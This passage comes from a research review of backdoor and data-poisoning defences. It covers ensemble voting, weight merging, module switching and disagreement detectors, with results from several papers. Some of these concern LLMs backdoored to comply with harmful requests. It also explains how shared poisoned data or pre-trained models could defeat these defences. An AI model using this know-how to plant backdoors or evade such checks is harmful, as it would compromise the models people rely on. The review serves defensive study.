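DPA spreads poisoned examples roughly evenly over the members, which is the worst arrangement for the defender if each member gets enough of them to learn the backdoor. A defender who could recognise suspicious examples might put them all in one member's training data and let the other members outvote it. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, tried this on tabular data instead of images. The attacker changed labels and used no trigger, so the results are only indirect evidence about backdoors.

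They scored each example on its distance from the boundary between the classes, its distance from the centre of its class, and how it compared with its neighbours. One version of their method sent the highest-risk examples to a single member and spread the rest evenly. They measured *recall*, the share of the attacked class that the ensemble still recognised.

On a dataset of spam emails, a single model trained on the poisoned data had an average recall of 0.804. Sending all the poisoned examples to one ensemble member, which required knowing which examples were poisoned, raised recall to 0.845. Spreading them evenly across members gave 0.816. Using risk scores instead of perfect knowledge achieved 48% of the possible improvement, compared with 33% for assignment by hash, but these gains were small in absolute terms (0.020 and 0.014). The thresholds for the risk scores differed between the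 two attacks tested, and a real defender wouldn't know which attack to expect.

Deleting the known poisoned examples worked better than isolating them, with a recall of 0.874. Isolation is mainly useful when the defender is unsure, because a clean example that looks suspicious still contributes to one member.

On the other dataset, which describes molecules, splitting the data lowered recall. Even when the split was made with perfect knowledge of the poison, the ensembles had a recall of 0.722, compared with 0.793 for a single model trained on all the poisoned data. The dataset had only 1,525 training examples, and the poisoned ones were concentrated in a few regions, so moving them left most ensemble members with few examples from those regions.

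Assigning data by risk also invalidates the DPA certificate, whose proof requires each example's assignment to depend on that example alone. An example's risk score depends on its neighbours and on the centre of its class, so adding one poisoned example can change the scores of others and move them to different members.

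## What if the networks come from different suppliers?

Suppliers with their own data can each train an accurate network, which avoids the main drawback of splitting one dataset. A poisoned supplier still controls only one vote, but this protection depends on how separate the suppliers actually are.

### Seven networks with seven triggers

Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh (2025), in *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation*, simulated seven suppliers. For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, they set aside 80% of the training images as a common pool, and each supplier drew a random 40% of that pool. For CIFAR-10, this gave each supplier 16,000 images. Each supplier then poisoned 1% of its images with its own trigger and trained a 34-layer ResNet. Some triggers were patches of solid colour, checkerboard or random noise, and others blended a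 faint picture into the whole image. All seven backdoors targeted class 0.

In the table, attack success for a single network is measured on its own trigger. For the votes and the clean network, it is an average over all seven triggers.

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Single backdoored networks | 98.4–99.3% | 99.9–100% |
| MNIST | Soft vote | 99.5% | 17.2% |
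| MNIST | Hard vote | 99.5% | 5.6% |
| MNIST | One clean network | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Single backdoored networks | 72.9–78.8% | 76.4–99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Soft vote | 83.9% | 12.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hard vote | 83.1% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | One clean network | 85.3% | 2.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the hard vote avoided the attacker's label about as often as the clean network did, although every voter had a backdoor. It also labelled 76.9% of triggered images correctly, compared with 76.7% for the clean network. The soft vote did worse on both datasets, probably because the network that responded to the trigger was more confident than the others.

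But only one of the seven networks had learned each trigger, so the experiment tests whether six networks can outvote one. It gives little evidence about a trigger that several networks share.

A small change to the design would probably have reversed the result. Suppose the attacker had poisoned 1% of the common pool before the suppliers drew from it. For CIFAR-10 that is 400 images, and each supplier would have drawn about 160 of them, the same number as each one poisoned in the actual experiment. Now all seven networks would have learned the same trigger. The single CIFAR-10 networks followed their triggers 90.6% of the time on average, and if all seven had followed one trigger at that rate, the voting bound implies that a hard vote would have left attack success at 81% or more. (This is an inference, since Heydari and colleagues did not run this version.)

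### Triggers that resemble each other

On MNIST, the triggers never fooled the clean network, yet 5.6% of the attacks still won the hard vote. At least one network must therefore have voted for class 0 on images with a trigger it had never trained on. The 5.6% is an average over seven triggers, so it could come from a single trigger that won 39% of the time while the rest never won. The soft-vote average is too high to come from a single trigger. One that always won would add only 14.3% to the average, so at least two must have won the soft vote some of the time.

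Heydari and colleagues suggest that a network may generalise from its own trigger to others that look similar. To make the CIFAR-10 test harder, they made three of the triggers about 75% alike. They did not deliberately make the MNIST triggers similar, but under the hard vote attack success was 5.6 points above the clean network's level on MNIST and only 2.2 points above it on CIFAR-10. The two datasets differ in too many ways for this comparison to establish how much similarity matters.

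Heydari and colleagues also made heat maps of which parts of an image drove the prediction. For one backdoored network, the maps highlighted the trigger area for all seven triggers, although its training data contained only one of them. That fits their suggestion, but the maps cover one example image per dataset. They describe a fuller test, which would measure how often each network follows each of the other six triggers, but give no figures from it.

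Their own defence goes further than voting. They average the seven networks' outputs and train a new network to imitate the average, using a small set of clean, correctly labelled images. They then train a smaller network to imitate that one in the same way. This technique, called *knowledge distillation*, is useful here because the user only has to run one network instead of seven.

On MNIST it cut attack success to 0.1% with 98.9% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the first new network had an attack success of 2.6% but a clean accuracy of only 68.6%, and the smaller one had 5.4% and 66.8%. The plain hard vote was about as resistant as the smaller network and 16 points more accurate. Heydari and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy partly to the small clean set, which had 4,000 images, a tenth of the pool. They do not report results for a network trained on those images alone, so it is hard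 to tell how much the seven suspect networks contributed.

### How many poisoned suppliers a vote can tolerate

In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) tested the same trigger in several networks at once. They considered data owners who want a joint classifier but can't show one another their data. The usual solution is secure multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic methods for computing a joint result from private inputs. It keeps the data secret, so nobody can inspect them for poison.

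In SafeNet, each data owner trains a separate model, and the models take a majority vote. In one experiment, 20 owners supplied data for telling the digit 1 from the digit 7, and the attacker used a white pixel in the top-left corner as a backdoor trigger. When a single model was trained on everyone's data, one poisoned owner was enough for the attack to succeed on all 100 test images. With SafeNet, it succeeded on none of them with up to nine poisoned owners, all using the same trigger. SafeNet also discards models with low accuracy on a shared validation set, but this doesn't remove a backdoored model that is accurate on that set.

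A short calculation gives the number of poisoned owners the vote can tolerate. Suppose t of m models are poisoned and always vote for the attacker, and each clean model is wrong with probability p. The expected number of correct votes is (m − t)(1 − p). For this to exceed half of m, t must be less than

m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p))

which is the bound that Chaudhari and colleagues give. With 20 owners, the vote can tolerate nine poisoned ones if clean models are wrong 2% of the time, seven if they are wrong 20% of the time, and only three at 40%. Inaccurate honest suppliers therefore use up much of the margin before any attack begins. The bound also assumes that clean models make independent mistakes, which is optimistic for models that learn the same task.

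On Fashion-MNIST, with ten owners and small neural networks, the vote withstood the backdoor with up to four poisoned owners, even when the attacker could choose a different four for every test image and dictate their votes. As with Deep Partition Aggregation, the winning margin gives a certificate, but this one is for a number of poisoned owners instead of poisoned examples. An owner that poisons every image it has still counts as only one.

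The guarantee was weaker on CIFAR-10, where ten owners each trained the last layer of a network pre-trained on ImageNet. The ensemble reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 54.0% for one owner's model and 65% for a model trained on the combined data. Its guaranteed accuracy fell to 51.9% with one poisoned owner and 39.8% with two.

A minority can also change the vote when the honest models are already uncertain. In an attack without a trigger, Chaudhari and colleagues gave one owner in ten wrong labels for 100 chosen test images from Fashion-MNIST. This changed the vote on 32% of the images when they were hard for a classifier, and on none when they were easy.

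### Averaging the weights of several models

*Merging* averages the weights of several models into one model, as in stochastic weight averaging, but the models come from different training runs instead of a single run. They need the same architecture and task, and in practice they usually start from the same pre-trained model.

*Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed merging as a defence for language models. One test averaged the weights of a clean model with those of a model whose backdoor made it judge texts as positive. Attack success fell from 92% to 18%. The clean model alone scored 15%, so almost none of the backdoor's effect remained.

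Two models were not always enough to stop an attack. The table shows attack success for BERT, a smaller language model, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each row is a separate backdoor, and all five are meant to make the model classify reviews as negative.

| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Merged with one clean model | All five backdoored models merged | Clean model alone |
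|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| An inserted sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| A fixed sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Chosen synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 21.5% |
| Words associated with the target label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 41.4% |

Merging five backdoored models worked better than merging one of them with a clean model. This makes sense if each backdoor is in only one model, because averaging five models leaves a fifth of each attacker's change to the weights, while averaging two leaves half. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93% throughout.

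A single clean model helped less when it was trained on other data. Merging the rare-word model with a clean one trained on reviews from the film site IMDb left attack success at 99.5%, but merging it with three clean models trained on reviews from different sites reduced it to 13.1%. Training time matters too. When the backdoored model had trained for nine epochs and the clean model for three, the attack still worked 67.3% of the time.

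### What happens when merged models share a backdoor

Arora and colleagues allowed the other models in a merge to have backdoors, but only with different triggers. The first page to look to for the shared case is a follow-up by an overlapping team. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, begin with a simple network of two layers and no nonlinear steps, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Fine-tuning changes the layers by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂. If the product of the two changes is small enough to ignore, the output becomes

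(S + B)x, where S = W₂W₁ and B = W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁

S is what the network learned in pre-training and B is the backdoor. Averaging the weights of two such models, i and j, gives a backdoor of

(Bᵢ + Bⱼ) / 2

Averaging the two models halves the response to a trigger if only model i responds, but doesn't weaken it if both respond in the same way. The paper doesn't cover the second case, but it follows from the formula.

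Li, Arora and colleagues propose combining whole parts of different models instead of averaging the models. In the two-layer case, one new model combines layer 1 of model i with layer 2 of model j, and a second combines layer 1 of j with layer 2 of i. The paper's equations imply that the backdoors of the two new models always add up to Bᵢ + Bⱼ. With a shared backdoor, one new model can respond less to the trigger only if the other responds more, so the defender has to pick the right one. For real networks, their method searches for good combinations of parts and uses 20 to 50 clean examples per class to choose among the results.

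On film reviews with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, averaging two models with different backdoors left an average attack success rate of 32% to 62%, depending on the pair, compared with 22% to 40% for switching parts between them. When one model was clean and the other had learned rare-word triggers, the rate was 39% with averaging and 12% with switching. When some of the models shared a backdoor, averaging protected only as well as merging fewer models would. Switching parts did better than averaging there, and also when two models had the same trigger.

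They also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 images, where attack success on a clean network was about 10%. Averaging a clean model with one backdoored by PhysicalBA, an attack meant for real objects in front of a camera, cut attack success from 89.4% to 10.1%. Averaging the PhysicalBA model with a BadNets model left the PhysicalBA trigger with a 39.5% success rate, and the BadNets trigger had a 39.6% success rate on the same merged network. The two triggers' success rates also matched to within 0.1 points under all three other ways of combining the models. The simplest explanation is that both triggers activate much the same response, so the second model reinforced the backdoor instead of diluting it. Li, Arora and colleagues don't discuss this, and confirming it would require measuring how each model responds to the other's trigger.

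An attacker can also design a backdoor to work after a victim merges the attacker's model with others. *BadMerging* (2024) reports that such backdoors had a high success rate and that the defences it tested failed to detect them.

### Using disagreement as an alarm

Networks from different suppliers can be useful even if the user trusts only one of them to classify inputs. If a trigger fools that network but not another, the two will disagree, and the user can reject the input.

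*NTD* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector based on this idea. A suspect network first assigns the input to a class. The detector then passes the input and a few clean images of that class through a second network from another source, and compares the input's internal representation with those of the clean images. If the suspect network labels a photograph of cattle with a trigger as "elephant", the second network's representation of it will differ from those of real elephants, and the detector will raise an alarm. The second network doesn't need to have been trained to recognise these classes, so a free model from a public repository is enough.

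The user sets the alarm threshold by deciding what share of clean inputs the detector may reject. On a task with 79 faces and a target of 1% false alarms, the detector missed about 2% of triggered images. On Chinese traffic signs, it missed 2% to 4%, with a similar rate of false alarms. On a task with ten kinds of animal and a target of 6% false alarms, it missed 0.6% of triggered images when the attacker chose the class "spider" and 23.5% when the attacker chose "dog". Photographs of dogs vary a lot, and dogs resemble sheep, cattle and horses, so the second network can't easily distinguish other images from those of dogs.

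These figures show only how well a clean network detects a wrong label. Li, Ma and colleagues did not train any backdoored networks. They assumed that the attack always worked on the suspect network, and used second networks that had no connection to the triggers. The tests therefore did not check the method's premise, which is that a backdoor in one network has no effect on another. Li, Ma and colleagues say that the two networks must come from different sources and must not contain the same backdoor. The second network may have a backdoor, as long as it's a different one.

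### When separate suppliers are not separate

Two suppliers who have never heard of each other may collect the same images from the web. If those images include enough poison, both networks will usually learn the trigger, as networks trained from different seeds do. The alarm would then fail as well as the vote. In Granziol's experiments, adding the trigger moved a network's internal representation of an image close to those of the target class. If the second network has learned the same backdoor, a triggered photograph of cattle will look like an elephant to it too, and the detector will find nothing wrong. (This is an inference, because no one tested the detector on such a pair.)

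A common pre-trained model creates a similar problem with much less effort for the attacker. Chaudhari and colleagues let all owners start from one pre-trained model and train only its last layers. Voting then needs little extra computation, because a single pass through the common layers serves every owner. They point out that their guarantee then holds only if nobody has tampered with the pre-trained model. Any trigger response in the common layers is passed on to every owner's model, whatever data they use afterwards.

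The owners' models might still give triggered inputs different labels, as networks with different fine-tuning seeds did in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*. But if the owners train only a last layer, on similar data, their models would all map the same representation to a label in much the same way, so many of them would probably agree on the label.

Even a clean pre-trained model can pass a common weakness to the models fine-tuned from it. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) notes earlier evidence that pre-trained models can have *inherent triggers*, patterns that act like a backdoor although nobody planted one. Merging is especially exposed to shared weaknesses, since the models it combines usually start from the same pre-trained model.

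It therefore makes more sense for a defender to count separate origins than suppliers. If four of seven networks descend from one downloaded model, an attacker who controls that download may control the majority. A supplier's name doesn't reveal a shared origin, and a user who receives only the finished weights may have no way to check which images were used to train them.

### Different triggers with similar effects

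Suppose the suppliers really are separate and each has a different backdoor. There is some recent evidence that the backdoors could still have something in common. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, studied language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests. For a trigger t, they measured the average change it causes in the model's internal activations h at each layer:

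change(t) = average over prompts x of [ h(x with t) − h(x) ]

They then compared these changes for pairs of triggers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind, such as two inserted strings, and still 0.6 to 0.8 for different kinds, such as an inserted string and a Shakespearean style.

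Part of this similarity may simply reflect what the model is about to write, since both triggers lead to a harmful answer to the same request, and similar answers could require similar activations. Iwahana and colleagues found that the similarity stayed high on the four prompts, out of 99, where the two triggers produced clearly different answers. They also tested text optimised to break a finished model's refusals without any backdoor. On 16 prompts where this text led to nearly the same answer as the triggers, the two triggers' internal effects were more similar to each other than to that of the text. Both checks are evidence against the explanation that the similarity comes from the answers, but they rest on very few examples, and Iwahana and colleagues call the first one supporting evidence rather than a definitive test.

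A more important limit for ensembles is that both backdoors were in the same model. Training one model on two triggers may lead it to reuse a single mechanism, but this reason for sharing a mechanism would not apply to models from two suppliers. One measurement from the same experiments is relevant to separate suppliers. Before adding a second backdoor, Iwahana and colleagues tested its trigger, the word "BadMagic", on models whose only backdoor trigger was a long random string.

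| Model | Complies without a trigger | Complies with the unfamiliar trigger | Complies with its own trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5% | 33% | 84% |
| Qwen | 14% | 34% | 85% |
| Mistral | 4% | 12% | 78% |

So a model with one backdoor can respond to another attacker's trigger, though much less often than to its own. This would weaken voting as a defence. Suppose seven models vote on whether to comply with a request, and one has been backdoored with the attacker's trigger. The attacker then needs three of the other six to comply. If each does so 5% of the time, independently, the attack succeeds 0.2% of the time. If each does so 33% of the time, it succeeds 32% of the time. The effect seems to depend on the kind of trigger, because Llama models whose own trigger was a writing style or a sentence structure complied with "BadMagic" only 9% and 5% of the time, respectively.

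Iwahana and colleagues use the similarity as a defence. They plant a backdoor with a trigger they know, then train the model to refuse when that trigger appears. The success rate of attacks using an unknown random string in Llama fell from 84% to 1%, and of those using an unknown Shakespearean style from 93% to 7%. It barely fell when the planted backdoor was meant to make the model insult the user, which was not the attacker's aim, so the defender has to guess what that aim is.

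Backdoors in different models don't necessarily reinforce each other just because they share a target label. All five backdoors in the merged BERT models had the same target label, and averaging still removed most of their effect. This may be because a backdoor has two parts, one that detects the trigger and one that produces the attacker's answer. Models with different triggers would share only the second part, and averaging would dilute the first. If so, merging should fail mainly when the models also detect the same trigger, as appears to happen with the BadNets and PhysicalBA pair.
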